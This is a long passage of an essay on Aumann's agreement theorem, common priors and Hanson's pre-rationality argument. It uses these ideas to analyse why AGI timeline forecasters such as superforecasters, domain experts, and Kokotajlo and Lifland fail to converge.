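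A crux resolves a disagreement completely when two people agree about what each answer would mean and disagree only about which answer is likely. The two groups were seldom in that position. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. In the institute's example of a fairly informative question, an event has a 20% chance of happening. A sceptic's forecast would rise from 1% to 3.4% if it happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. Either change is proportionally large, but both forecasts are still far below 20%.

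Another of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks the likelier reason is that participants would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information. If so, they treated some people's opinions as evidence but gave much less weight to their opponents' opinions.

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The second question is much vaguer, so two people could expect the same events and answer it differently. For example, a commenter on the institute's post asked whether it would count a world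 in which people defer to AI advisers who faithfully represent them. This vagueness might account for some of the 405-year gap, though surely not most of it.

### Moving together and moving closer

Forecasters have changed their dates a great deal in recent years, mostly to earlier ones. Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the economy by comparing computing trends with the human brain. According to Hadshar, her median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. One tournament team noted that the median for a weak form of AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had come six years closer during 2022.

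A Bayesian cannot foresee the direction of her own revisions, just as she cannot publicly foresee the direction of someone else's. If she expected to be at 40% next year, she should be at 40% now. She can still revise repeatedly in one direction if the news keeps surprising her. If she gives AGI by some date a 20% chance, her later numbers must average 20%, so she should think there is at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 60%. Such a rise is unlikely but plausible, and forecasters who read the same news will tend to be surprised in the same direction. Shared revisions are therefore weak evidence that anyone has reasoned badly.

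They are also weak evidence that anyone has persuaded anyone else. The change in two forecasters' average date measures their shared movement, and the change in the gap between their dates measures how far they converged. Even a change in the gap can mislead, because shared evidence can narrow or widen it without either person responding to the other. In the first example of Bayes' rule above, two people with different priors saw the same result and ended up eight points further apart.

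Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed this problem in a four-hour podcast in 2025, when they were colleagues at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Barnett expected annual US economic growth to exceed 5% in 10 to 15 years, and Erdil expected this in 30 to 35. In late 2023, Erdil had thought that an AI able to do any remote job was about 40 years away. He had since moved that date forward by about nine years, to around 2055, because AI had improved at mathematics and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected.

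Barnett asked why, if Erdil kept revising in one direction, he didn't "update all the way". Erdil answered that the surprises had been in particular areas, and that progress in planning and common sense, which he thought mattered more for the economy, still seemed slow and hard to extrapolate. His answer is reasonable if he expects his next surprise to be as likely to lengthen his timeline as to shorten it, but not if he expects his estimate to be 2045 in two years' time. Erdil had moved towards Barnett's dates, but in response to events that Barnett could also see, and their estimates were still about 20 years apart.

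Kokotajlo and Lifland are a closer pair. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both medians became about a year and a half earlier, and the gap between them shrank by about three months, which is small enough to come from rounding dates to "early", "mid" and "late". Counted from April 2026, Lifland's expected wait went from about 1.6 times as long as Kokotajlo's to about 1.9 times. The gap therefore widened as a ratio, which is a natural measure for forecasts that extrapolate doubling times.

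Before the update, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by late 2029. If Lifland knew this and shared his prior, Lifland's next probability for that event should have been 50% on average. His new median was mid-2030, so he still gave it less than 50%, even after news that had moved both men towards earlier dates. One such difference could easily happen by chance. But anyone who followed the two of them could have predicted that Lifland's date would be later than Kokotajlo's, and Hanson's result rules out this kind of public prediction.

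In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the groups moved more relative to each other. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for the four-part system was 14 years later than the experts'. In the 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The 2026 definition is far more demanding, yet the superforecasters' date was 13 years earlier than before, while the experts' was four years later. Some of this comes from the 2026 assumption that AGI arrives this century, which makes the dates earlier, and the panels had different members. Even so, the superforecasters probably shortened their timelines much more than the experts did, and the order of the two groups reversed. We can't tell from the medians whether the superforecasters were listening to experts or watching the same AI systems as everyone else.

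### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, researchers can keep out news and control what everyone has seen. Cowen and Hanson cite an unpublished 2004 experiment by Hanson and William Nelson, in which disagreement persisted and people could publicly predict whether someone else's opinion would be higher or lower than their own. An unpublished manuscript is weak evidence for such a general claim, but later experiments give more detail.

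In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave their subjects a common prior by showing them the urns the evidence would come from. The answer depended on two unknowns, and learning about only one did not help. Each subject got a private clue about the first unknown. One group then saw a series of public clues about only the second unknown, while a control group saw public clues about both.

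The algorithm and chip example works the same way. AGI arrives by 2035 only if the best algorithm suits the chip that becomes plentiful. Alice and Bob now each have a private hint about the chip that is right 70% of the time, and their hints conflict. At first both give AGI a 50% chance, because neither knows which chip the algorithm needs. When researchers publish the answer, Alice goes to 70% and Bob goes to 30%. The same public evidence has moved their forecasts apart, although they share a prior and have made no mistakes. When they exchange forecasts, each can work out that the other's hint conflicts with their own, and both should return to 50%.

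Andreoni and Mylovanov tested that last step. In the final round, they showed subjects all the earlier choices of the others in their group, which was enough to work out the others' private clues. A sizeable minority of subjects kept their opposing views. On average, subjects weighted their own information more than twice as heavily as that of the five others in their group. They discounted evidence only when they had to infer it from other people's choices, not when the experimenters showed it to them directly.

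About 20% of subjects erred in the first round by favouring one answer when the evidence did not support either. This group weighted their own information more than ten times as heavily as other people's. The rest gave their own information about 50% more weight than other people's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the persistent disagreement therefore came from a minority who hardly learned from others. Andreoni and Mylovanov attribute this to excessive scepticism about other people's decision-making.

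These weights give a rough standard for Kokotajlo and Lifland. If each weighted his own date twice as heavily as the other's, each would move a third of the way, and one exchange would cut a 27-month gap to nine months. For the gap to narrow by only three months, each would have to weight his own date about 17 times as heavily as the other's. The comparison is unfair to them in one respect, because they had talked for years and each may have allowed for the other's view long before the spring. If so, the gap is what remained after each had deferred as much as he thought right.

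In the most recent experiment, reported in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) asked about 600 people in the United States how likely various factual statements were to be true, for instance that rhino horn contains the same protein as hair. Some participants then predicted the average answer that earlier participants with a given opinion gave after receiving a clue. The people predicting knew whether the clue was 65% or 90% accurate, but not what it was.

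When participants' own opinions were within five points of the earlier group's, they predicted almost no change on average, as Bayesians should. The average predicted change was not significantly different from zero at 65% accuracy and was about five points at 90%. People who agree seem not to expect evidence to move the other person in any particular direction.

People with different priors should instead each expect evidence to move the other toward their own view, according to a 2021 result by Navin Kartik and colleagues that Agranov and Detkova use. Suppose Alice gives a statement a 60% chance and Bob gives it 10%, and neither treats the other's number as evidence. Both are about to see a report of known accuracy. Agranov and Detkova's formula gives these expectations.

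| Accuracy of the report | What Alice expects Bob to say | What Bob expects Alice to say |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 10% | 60% |
| 65% | 12% | 56% |
| 90% | 30% | 28% |
| 100% | 60% | 10% |

At 90% accuracy, Alice expects Bob to triple his estimate and still end up 30 points below hers. She can tell him this, and he will agree that she should expect it, given her prior. If they had a common prior, telling him the prediction would make it false. A forecaster who says "the evidence will bring you round eventually, but you'll still be behind me next year" is therefore behaving like someone with a different prior, as is an opponent who says the same in return.

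The participants did expect this kind of movement. They predicted that a clue with 65% accuracy would bring the others' average about 12 points closer to their own opinion, and that a clue with 90% accuracy would bring it about 17 points closer. The gap between the predicted shifts for strong and weak clues was much smaller than Bayes' rule implies, and it disappeared for politically charged statements.

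The main cause was that people overestimated how stubborn others were. When Bayes' rule implied a ten-point increase in belief, participants raised their own beliefs by about six points but predicted that others would raise theirs by only about four. Participants even revised beliefs they had said they were 100% sure of, which a strict Bayesian could never do. After receiving a clue pointing the other way, they lowered those beliefs to 80% at the median and 63% on average. A forecaster who stops sending evidence to a colleague because they think the colleague will never change their mind may also be overestimating that colleague's stubbornness.

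## Whether the forecasters share a prior

Agranov and Detkova's participants expected evidence to draw other people towards their own opinions, which is what people with different priors should expect. If Kokotajlo and Lifland have different priors too, Aumann's theorem does not apply to them. Both could reason perfectly, know each other's dates exactly and never agree. Theorists have relaxed most of Aumann's other conditions without losing much of his result, but Cowen and Hanson, who reviewed that work, conclude that the common prior cannot be relaxed in the same way.

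### What a prior includes

A prior in Aumann's sense assigns a probability to every state, and each state includes both whether AGI arrives and what evidence turns up. The prior therefore determines how likely each piece of evidence is if AGI arrives and if it doesn't.

Suppose Alice and Bob both give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and an AI system is about to attempt a month-long software project. Alice thinks it has an 80% chance of succeeding if AGI will arrive by 2035 and a 40% chance if it won't. Bob thinks such projects reveal little about other kinds of work, so he puts the chance at 60% either way.

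| State | Alice's prior | Bob's prior |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035, project succeeds | 24% | 18% |
| AGI by 2035, project fails | 6% | 12% |
| No AGI by 2035, project succeeds | 28% | 42% |
| No AGI by 2035, project fails | 42% | 28% |

The project succeeds. Alice moves to 24/52, or 46%, and Bob stays at 18/60, or 30%. They began with the same probability of AGI, saw the same result and conditioned correctly, but they never had a common prior because their columns differ. Exchanging numbers won't help, since Bob already knows what Alice saw and learns nothing from her 46%.

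Aaronson points out that Alice and Bob cannot share a prior and differ only in how they interpret the evidence, because a shared prior would include shared probabilities for every way of weighing evidence. Suppose their shared prior gave equal chances to Alice's view of the project and to Bob's. A success would then have a 70% chance if AGI is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't, so seeing one would move both to 37.5%. They could differ only if one of them had evidence about which view was right, and exchanging numbers would tend to pass that evidence on.

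Economists often avoid the problem by assuming a common prior. Overcoming Bias' *Rationality Requires Common Priors* notes that when a situation has a natural likelihood function, meaning agreed chances of each outcome under each hypothesis, modelers usually assume that everyone's prior matches it. Coin flips and urn draws have such a function, but nobody has one for what a benchmark score implies about the date of AGI.

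### Seventy years without AGI

A long shared record may do little to bring different priors together. In a simple model, each year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, is a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't. The yearly chance of success is constant but unknown, and each forecaster has a Beta(1, m − 1) prior for it, a standard probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of 1/m. A forecaster with m = 100 therefore gave the first year a 1% chance.

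Each failure adds one to the denominator, so after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(m + n). The chance that the next k years all fail is a product of fractions:

(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance that AGI arrives within k years is k/(m + n + k − 1). AGI did not arrive in any of the 70 years from 1956 to 2025, so n = 70 and the chance that it arrives in the next ten years is 10/(m + 79). This is 5.6% for m = 100 and 0.9% for m = 1,000.

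At the start of 1956, the same two forecasters would have given AGI within ten years a 9.2% and a 1.0% chance. Seventy years of shared evidence have reduced the ratio between their forecasts only from about nine to six. It would take 791 years without AGI, counted from 1956, to bring the forecasts within a factor of two of each other. The evidence has so little effect because neither forecaster finds it surprising. The forecaster with m = 100 would have given seventy failures in a row a 59% chance, and the one with m = 1,000 would have given them a 93% chance.

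In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann recalls that Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of personal probability, liked to point out that people with different "reasonable" priors will reach similar conclusions given enough observations. Forecasters who treat each year as one observation would need centuries to gather enough.

Forecasters must also decide what counts as a trial. If research effort has doubled every decade since 1956, the next decade will contain about as much effort as all the earlier decades combined. The table compares counting trials by year with counting them by effort, with the effort up to 2025 again set equal to seventy trials.

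| Chance of AGI in the ten years after 2025 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each year is a trial | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Each equal amount of effort is a trial | 29% | 6% |

Two people who both choose m = 100 can thus arrive at 5.6% and 29%. They cannot tell from the record which kind of trial is right, because no trial of either kind has succeeded.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, develops this approach much further. Davidson set aside nearly all the evidence about how good AI systems were. He asked what someone should expect if they knew only when the field began, roughly how much had gone into it and that it had not yet succeeded. To choose the chance of success on the first trial, he compared AGI with reference classes such as ambitious technologies that scientists were seriously trying to build. He measured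 trials in calendar years, research effort and computing power. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and he thought that reasonable choices could give about 1% to 18%.

Forecasters now rely less on priors of this kind. Someone who only counts failed years must lower the chance of AGI slightly after each one, but most forecasters have moved their dates earlier as AI systems have improved. Some, such as the AI Futures Project's members, now extrapolate METR's time horizons instead. They still have to choose a prior for how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, because past time horizons show only how fast horizons have grown. Kokotajlo estimates one year and Lifland 125 years, and no company has yet tested either estimate by replacing its engineers with AI.

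### The case for a common prior

Economists sometimes call the common prior assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. Aumann defends it by arguing that people with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but people "who have always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for doing so.

He asks why economists accept personal tastes but hardly ever use personal probabilities in their models. He answers that people can't sensibly ask an expert what to like, but they do ask experts how likely something is. People also criticise one another for wishful thinking, which would make no sense if a probability were just another taste. A government that consults AGI forecasters wants to learn about AI, but to the extent that their priors reflect temperament, it learns about the forecasters instead.

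Aumann also defends the common prior on practical grounds, arguing that models that allow different priors rule out very little. In one of his two-player games, whatever one player wins, the other loses. With a common prior, the only solution is for one player to win 1 and the other to lose 1, but different priors also allow a solution in which each expects to win 3. He thinks such solutions hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to analyse. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the more sweeping complaint that "anything can happen" once theorists drop the assumption. Alice and Bob's table supports this to a limited extent, because although their priors differ, anyone who knew both columns could have predicted exactly what each would say after the project succeeded or failed.

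Aumann adds that "information" can include experience, upbringing and genetic makeup. A superforecaster who has spent years studying base rates and a researcher who has spent them training models would then have different information but may well share a prior. This makes the doctrine much harder to refute. But if a career is information, a forecaster's probability reveals some of what they learned from it, so the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament should have reached the same probabilities after four months of discussion. A superforecaster would have had to think, "If I had trained models for ten years, I would say 45%", and give that as much weight as their own experience. Few people reason like this, and this broad definition of information makes the remaining 25-point gap harder to explain.

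Most people accept more than one prior, but not every prior. Cowen and Hanson observe that we usually expect a person to keep the same prior from one day to the next. A forecaster who gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, with no news in between, would seem irrational. Cowen and Hanson then ask why this requirement should apply only within one person. If it holds because Tuesday's forecaster descends causally from Monday's, it should also hold between parents and children, and therefore among all humans, who share ancestors.

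A defender of differing priors can answer that people's priors may differ from conception. Cowen and Hanson reply that DNA contains far too little information to encode detailed opinions on everything people dispute. Nobody inherits a view about time horizons, so any inherited difference would have to be general, such as a readiness to trust trends. Hanson later made a formal argument for common priors based on where priors come from.

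### Objections to the assumption

The most direct objection to the common prior assumption starts from the theorem itself. In a passage Lederman quotes from *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris reasons that people with common priors could never publicly disagree. Since apparently rational people often do, he concludes that the assumption will fail to explain important features of the world.

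Lederman thinks the usual argument for a common prior, that rational people with the same evidence should believe the same things, proves less than it seems to. It supports only the claim that they share a prior, and Aumann's proof also requires them to have common knowledge of which prior it is. Aumann treats this extra requirement as automatic. He argues that if Alice were unsure of Bob's prior, the model's states would be incomplete descriptions, and the modeller should split each one according to the priors Bob might have. Splitting the states lets the model represent Alice's uncertainty, but it doesn't tell her which prior Bob has.

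Lederman also considers a more modest version of the doctrine, which doesn't require one rational prior for all people and subjects. Scientists with similar training might have the same prior for their own field by the end of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work together on one model, are plausibly such a pair. Anyone who uses Morris's argument must conclude that even they don't share a prior or that one of them is irrational. Lederman's counterexamples avoid this conclusion only if the two lack common knowledge of how each other's minds work, despite years of explaining their reasoning to each other.

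In 1998 the economist Faruk Gul objected that it isn't clear what the prior is. In the abstract of *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, he distinguishes two readings of Aumann's model. If the states only represent what people now believe, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs, then the stage before anyone had information is meaningless, and so is the assumption that people shared a prior at that stage. If the prior stage is supposed to be real, Gul considers the approach "distinctively non-Bayesian" and the common prior problematic. AGI forecasting illustrates the first difficulty. Lifland can report his current median, but he never had a probability for AGI by 2030 while knowing nothing at all, not even what a computer is.

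Aumann replied to Gul the same year. According to Aaronson, he stressed that the issue is whether the common prior assumption is a useful idealisation, not whether it is true. Lederman quotes Aumann as restating that differences in probabilities "should reflect differences in information only". This defence doesn't require anyone to have lived through a prior stage. It uses the prior to separate the part of a disagreement that information explains from the rest. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, finds the defence purely formal and argues that it is hard to give the assumption any substantive meaning. He proposes reinterpreting it as a claim that people reason symmetrically.

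The reply works better if the common-prior assumption is treated as a standard for forecasters rather than a description of them, because the description predicts a convergence that hasn't happened. Under the standard, two forecasters who disagree should keep asking each other what they have seen until they agree or have nothing left to report.

### Aaronson's case for different priors

Aaronson agrees with Aumann that the common prior assumption should be judged by its usefulness, but thinks it isn't useful, at least for understanding disagreement. He says that Sunday school partly sets five-year-olds' priors, rather than giving them evidence with which to update a shared prior over possible religions.

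He has two deeper objections. First, if an adult is hardly the same person as the two-month-old he once was, it isn't obvious why the adult's beliefs must come from updating the baby's prior. Second, shared human genes can't determine the common prior, because a prior that covers everything must give some probability to having the experiences of a five-legged extraterrestrial, and the extraterrestrial's prior must give some to having ours. Before we and the extraterrestrial know who we will be, we have no reason to differ, so it would need the same prior as we do.

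The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a mathematical prior under which a sequence of experiences becomes less likely as the shortest program that produces it gets longer. Aaronson objects that actual experience seems needlessly complicated for such a prior, and that the choice of this measure of complexity over others is arbitrary. When several possibilities are about equally complex, their probabilities depend mainly on the choice of programming language. A similar problem affects AGI forecasts. Steady exponential growth in time horizons is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steepening curve on an ordinary one, so forecasters who assume the simplest trend can reach different forecasts depending on which chart they use.

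Aaronson explains differing priors through Shakespeare's Julius Caesar, who decides to go out on the Ides of March because he believes he is in no particular danger. In Aaronson's telling, Caesar has already taken account of the evidence, including the omens. He then chooses a prior that makes his murder unlikely, because with any other prior he would no longer be Caesar. Likewise, Alice and Bob's different priors are part of what makes them different people. Aaronson claims that more than one prior may be rational, though not every prior is, and that Alice can work out what she would believe under Bob's prior without being obliged to believe it.

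This account fits general attitudes better than particular dates. Someone who has always distrusted grand predictions might feel like a different person if they expected AGI in three years. But Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median by about a year and a half in one update without becoming different people. The Caesar example also supports Aumann's complaint about wishful thinking. If Caesar believes he is safe because of the kind of man he is, his friends learn nothing about the conspirators from his belief. Likewise, the public would have reason to ignore a date that a forecaster defended in this way.

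### Telling priors from information

Two forecasters can expose a difference in their priors by stating conditional forecasts before the evidence arrives. The averaging in Aumann's proof works for these too. If Alice and Bob share a prior, and their probabilities of AGI given some future result are common knowledge, both must equal the prior's probability of AGI given that result and everything in M. In the software example, Alice would say 46% if the project succeeds and 12.5% if it fails, and Bob would say 30% in both cases. These answers would reveal their different priors before the result is known, while both headline forecasts are still 30%.

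The cruxes in the 2023 collaboration were answers of this kind, and even the best of them would have closed less than half of the gap between the two groups. Some of the remaining gap could have come from information that the groups had failed to convey to each other, but each understood the other's arguments well.

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes a more exact test, which Samet devised in 1998. The test compares two series of answers. The first starts with Alice's forecast, followed by what Bob expects her forecast to be, then what Alice expects Bob's answer to be, and so on. The second starts with Bob's forecast and continues in the same way. If Alice and Bob have a common prior, both series approach the same number, the prior probability given what is common knowledge. If they don't, the two series will have different limits for at least one quantity. The earlier example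 with thirty equally likely states, in which Alice says 60% and Bob says 10%, gives these answers.

| Step | Starting with Alice's forecast | Starting with Bob's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60% | 10% |
| What the other expects it to be | 30% | 55% |
| What the forecaster expects that answer to be | 45% | 32.5% |
| What the other expects that answer to be | 37.5% | 43.75% |
| Limit | 40% | 40% |

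AGI arrives in twelve of the thirty states, so the prior is 40%. Now suppose that Alice and Bob are each certain of the other's number, certain that the other is certain, and so on. The first series then stays at 60% and the second at 10%, so they have no common prior. Close colleagues are much nearer to this second case. A few such questions could never prove that they lack a common prior, because a doubt further along might still bring the two series together, though it would have to be large.

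A cruder test, which needs no cooperation from the forecasters, is to compare their forecasts with those implied by an openly stated reference class. In 2022, someone who counted each year as a trial would have seen 66 failures and had 29 years left until the end of 2050. This gives a chance of 29/(m + 94), where 1/m is the chance of success initially assigned to the first year. The superforecasters' 20.5% on the Bostrom question corresponds to m of about 47. No sensible value of m produces the experts' 45.5%. Even m = 2, which treats every yearly chance of success as equally likely at the start, gives only 30%. The experts must have been counting something other than years or relying on the recent progress of AI systems.

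The tournament team traced its disagreement to whether members gave more weight to recent trends or to the long view. When people know the same facts but weigh them differently, the natural explanation is that their priors differ.

The difference in priors need not be large. The experts' median implies odds about 3.2 times as high as the superforecasters'. Alice thought the successful software project was twice as likely if AGI was coming, while Bob thought it equally likely either way. Two independent results read that differently would move two people's odds apart by a factor of four, more than enough to explain the gap between experts and superforecasters. If Lifland gave the Automated Coder 30% by mid-2028 against Kokotajlo's 50%, their odds would differ by a factor of only 2.3.

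The AI Futures Project's published parameters help separate differences in evidence from differences in priors. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's doubling times, 4 and 4.5 months, describe a trend that METR keeps measuring, so new data should bring the two figures together. If they stay apart, the men must disagree about how far to trust the measurements. No result yet bears directly on the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, but each man can say what he has seen that supports his figure. If Lifland has worked on large software projects that failed for reasons no benchmark captures, he can describe them, and Kokotajlo would lengthen his own estimate if they shared a prior. Any gap that remains after they have shared all such evidence comes from their priors or from experience that neither can put into words. If they were willing to bet against each other on the date, that would suggest that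 their priors differ.

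## Whether a forecaster can defend a different prior

If Kokotajlo and Lifland have different priors, each can ask how he got his prior and whether that origin gives him a reason to trust it more than the other's. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that it usually does not, and that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

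### Beliefs about where a prior came from

Learning how you came to hold a belief can be reason enough to give it up. Hanson suggests that if you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that this conviction came from an experiment that physically altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs, you would be irrational to keep it. He thinks it might be just as irrational to be more optimistic than your sister because of a random genetic lottery.

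In the standard Bayesian model, each person's prior is the same in every state, so everyone is certain of everyone's prior. The model therefore cannot represent how likely a person was to get a different prior, and Hanson embeds it in a larger model that can.

1. A pre-state is a pair. One part is an ordinary state, which settles whether AGI arrives by 2035. The other is an assignment of priors, which settles who gets which prior.
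2. Each person has a pre-agent, which represents the beliefs that person would have had before nature gave anyone a prior. These beliefs are counterfactual, since nobody was ever in that position.
3. The pre-agent's probabilities for the pre-states are the pre-prior. They cover how likely each person was to get one prior or another, and whether that has anything to do with AGI. Two people's pre-priors may differ.
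4. The pre-rationality condition connects the two levels. If Alice's pre-agent learns exactly which priors everyone got, its probability for any event must equal the one in Alice's actual prior.

In symbols, with q for Alice's pre-prior and E for an event:

q(E | Alice gets prior a, Bob gets prior b) = a(E)

Hanson's results all follow from Bob's prior appearing only on the left-hand side of the condition. Suppose nature could have given each person a prior with either a 60% or a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, and Alice got the 60% and Bob the 10%. If both are pre-rational, the condition fixes the chance of AGI in each pre-prior for every possible assignment of priors.

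| Alice gets | Bob gets | Chance of AGI in Alice's pre-prior | Chance of AGI in Bob's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Alice's column depends only on her own prior, so her pre-agent must think that AGI by 2035 is more likely in the worlds where she got the higher prior, and that Bob's prior adds no information once it knows hers.

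Bob's prior can still be informative to Alice's pre-agent if it tends to match hers. Suppose the pre-agent thinks each prior is equally likely to be 60% or 10%, and that the two match 80% of the time. If it learned only that Bob got 60%, it would put the probability of AGI at 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. If it learned only that he got 10%, it would put the probability at 20%. But Bob's prior is then evidence only about what Alice's prior is, so Alice can ignore it once she knows her own.

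The middle rows of the table show the effect of swapping the two priors. For Alice, the swap takes the chance of AGI by 2035 from 60% to 10%. Hanson's corollary is that if she thinks an event would have been just as likely after a swap, the two priors must give it the same probability. She must think AGI would have been just as likely after a swap if she thinks that the swap and the actual assignment were equally likely in worlds where AGI arrives by 2035, and also equally likely in worlds where it doesn't, because the two assignments are then equally good evidence about AGI. Bob's opinion is irrelevant, because any inconsistency is among Alice's own beliefs.

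### Two astronomers and two forecasters

Hanson illustrates this with two astronomers who have the same cosmological data. One thinks the universe is open and infinite, and the other thinks it is closed and finite. Both try to be Bayesians, so they attribute their disagreement to different priors. According to Hanson's result, neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors regardless of the universe's size. Each must believe that he would have had a prior favouring a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller universe really was more likely. He must also believe that his colleague's prior is related to the size of the universe only to the extent that it is related to his own prior.

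Neither astronomer can then believe that their priors differ because they inherited different genes in the usual way. The rules of inheritance are the same for both, and which genes each one gets has no connection with the size of the universe.

Suppose Kokotajlo and Lifland had shared all their evidence, and their dates differed only because their priors did. To be pre-rational, Kokotajlo would have to believe that if the Automated Coder had been further off, he would have started life more inclined to expect it late. He would also have to believe that Lifland's inclinations would have shifted only to the extent that they are correlated with his own. Lifland would have to believe the same with the roles reversed.

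The table's arithmetic shows how strong these beliefs must be. If Kokotajlo's odds on an Automated Coder by mid-2028 are 2.3 times Lifland's, as before, Kokotajlo must think the odds are 2.3 times as high given the priors the two actually received as they would be if those priors had been swapped. Lifland must think the same fact divides the odds by 2.3. For Alice at 60% and Bob at 10%, the factor is 13.5 in each direction. It would be surprising if the circumstances of two people's births were such strong evidence about AI.

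So two people who disagree about AGI because of their priors also disagree about how they came to think as they do, which is the "origin dispute" of Hanson's title. This second disagreement is strange because nothing that divides AGI forecasters, such as the value of benchmarks or the speed at which companies adopt new tools, bears on how genes or schooling shape a person's outlook. Overcoming Bias summarises what each must believe as "my prior had special origins".

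Alice could reply, in the spirit of Aaronson's Caesar, that anyone with Bob's prior would not have been her. If her pre-prior gives the swap zero probability, the probability of AGI after a swap is undefined and the corollary does not apply. She must still hold that Bob's prior has no connection with AGI, which is easy to believe if it came from a genetic lottery. It is harder to believe that the lottery could have given Bob any of several priors but her only one.

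### Training, track record and temperament

A pre-agent has no information, so it knows nothing about genes or schools. Hanson therefore conditions both sides of his equation on background information about how people come to have priors, and his results carry over. A forecaster can then use anything known about the origins of opinions to look for evidence that favours her own.

A forecaster would most likely defend a different prior by citing their training. But what an economist or a machine learning researcher learned in training belongs in their information partitions, as Aumann's broad use of "information" implied, so it cannot justify a different prior. When a reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that two witnesses' impressions of a passing car might count as different priors, the reply was that "Priors don't come from experience".

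Training also gives people habits that they never saw any evidence for, such as an instinct for which comparisons are serious. Hanson considers a cultural version of this, in which some children may be better than others at picking out the accurate parts of what the adults around them believe. If they are, he says, they have extracted more information, which again belongs in the partitions. If they merely copied different adults, the usual theories of how culture spreads give little reason to think that one child's copying tracked the truth better than another's.

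Schoenfield's *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* raises the same worry about religion, morality and politics, where people's beliefs closely resemble those of their parents and peers. The worry also applies to AGI forecasters. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and works among people who agree might have said 2050 if her first job had been in a different city. If the job taught her something, she can tell Bob what it was, or at least convey it through her forecast, but if it only surrounded her with confident people, that has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

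A record of accurate forecasts is a better reason to trust one person over another, but it should affect both people's estimates. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that exactly one of their priors is sound, and that their records make it two-thirds likely to be hers. Then both should give AGI by 2035 a chance of 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 10%, or about 43%. Bob would raise his estimate from 10%, and Alice would lower hers from 60%. If Bob replies that a record on questions about next year is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AGI, he may be right. But then he and Alice have different priors about what a record shows, and each would have to defend that difference.

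Temperament is the clearest example of an accident that shapes a forecaster's prior. Hanson cites a twin study that found genes influence attitudes. He notes that other researchers dispute such findings, but his argument depends only on the rules of inheritance. A brother and sister get their genes through the same random process, so if one of them inherits a gene for optimism, it isn't because optimism is warranted. LessWrong's *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives a cruder example, in which a drunk programmer sets an AI's optimism on a scale from −100 to +100 by mashing the number pad. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but the setting still skews its views about anything it doesn't know.

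Forecasters don't know when AGI will arrive, so they can't easily correct for such a setting. One commenter on Demski (2018), *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, argued that someone who has checked her past forecasts and corrected for overconfidence learns nothing new from hearing that she has a gene for optimism. That seems right for questions that resolve often. But another participant replied that where nobody can check the answer, she can at most find out that her estimates are higher than other people's.

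Temperament may also affect what people want from a forecast. A forecaster may much prefer warning the public five years too early to warning it one year too late, and others need not share that preference. She can act on it by warning people now, but it gives her no reason to state an earlier median than she believes.

### A robot with a coin-flip prior

The best-known objection to Hanson's condition comes from the cryptographer Wei Dai, who discussed it in two posts in 2009. In Demski's retelling, a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot gets the higher figure, and the programmer then tells it what happened.

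The robot's pre-agent should think that the programmer's flip has nothing to do with how other coins land, so its probability of heads must be the same whichever prior the robot got. Pre-rationality requires that probability to be 2/3 if the robot got the first prior and 1/3 if the second. No number satisfies both, so the robot can be pre-rational only by believing that the programmer's coin was linked to all the others. Yet the robot obeys every law of probability and conditions correctly on everything it hears.

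Dai concluded that pre-rationality amounts to believing that a rational process created you, which is false for most creatures. Hanson replied in the comments on Wei Dai (2009), *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, that he didn't see the connection, and that the point was to consider the information in the way you were created. Demski reads Hanson as claiming that people who know chance produced part of their prior should remove that part, not that inherited priors are rational. Demski also thinks there is something wrong with a robot that learns of the coin flip and still assigns a probability of 2/3, even though it breaks no law of probability.

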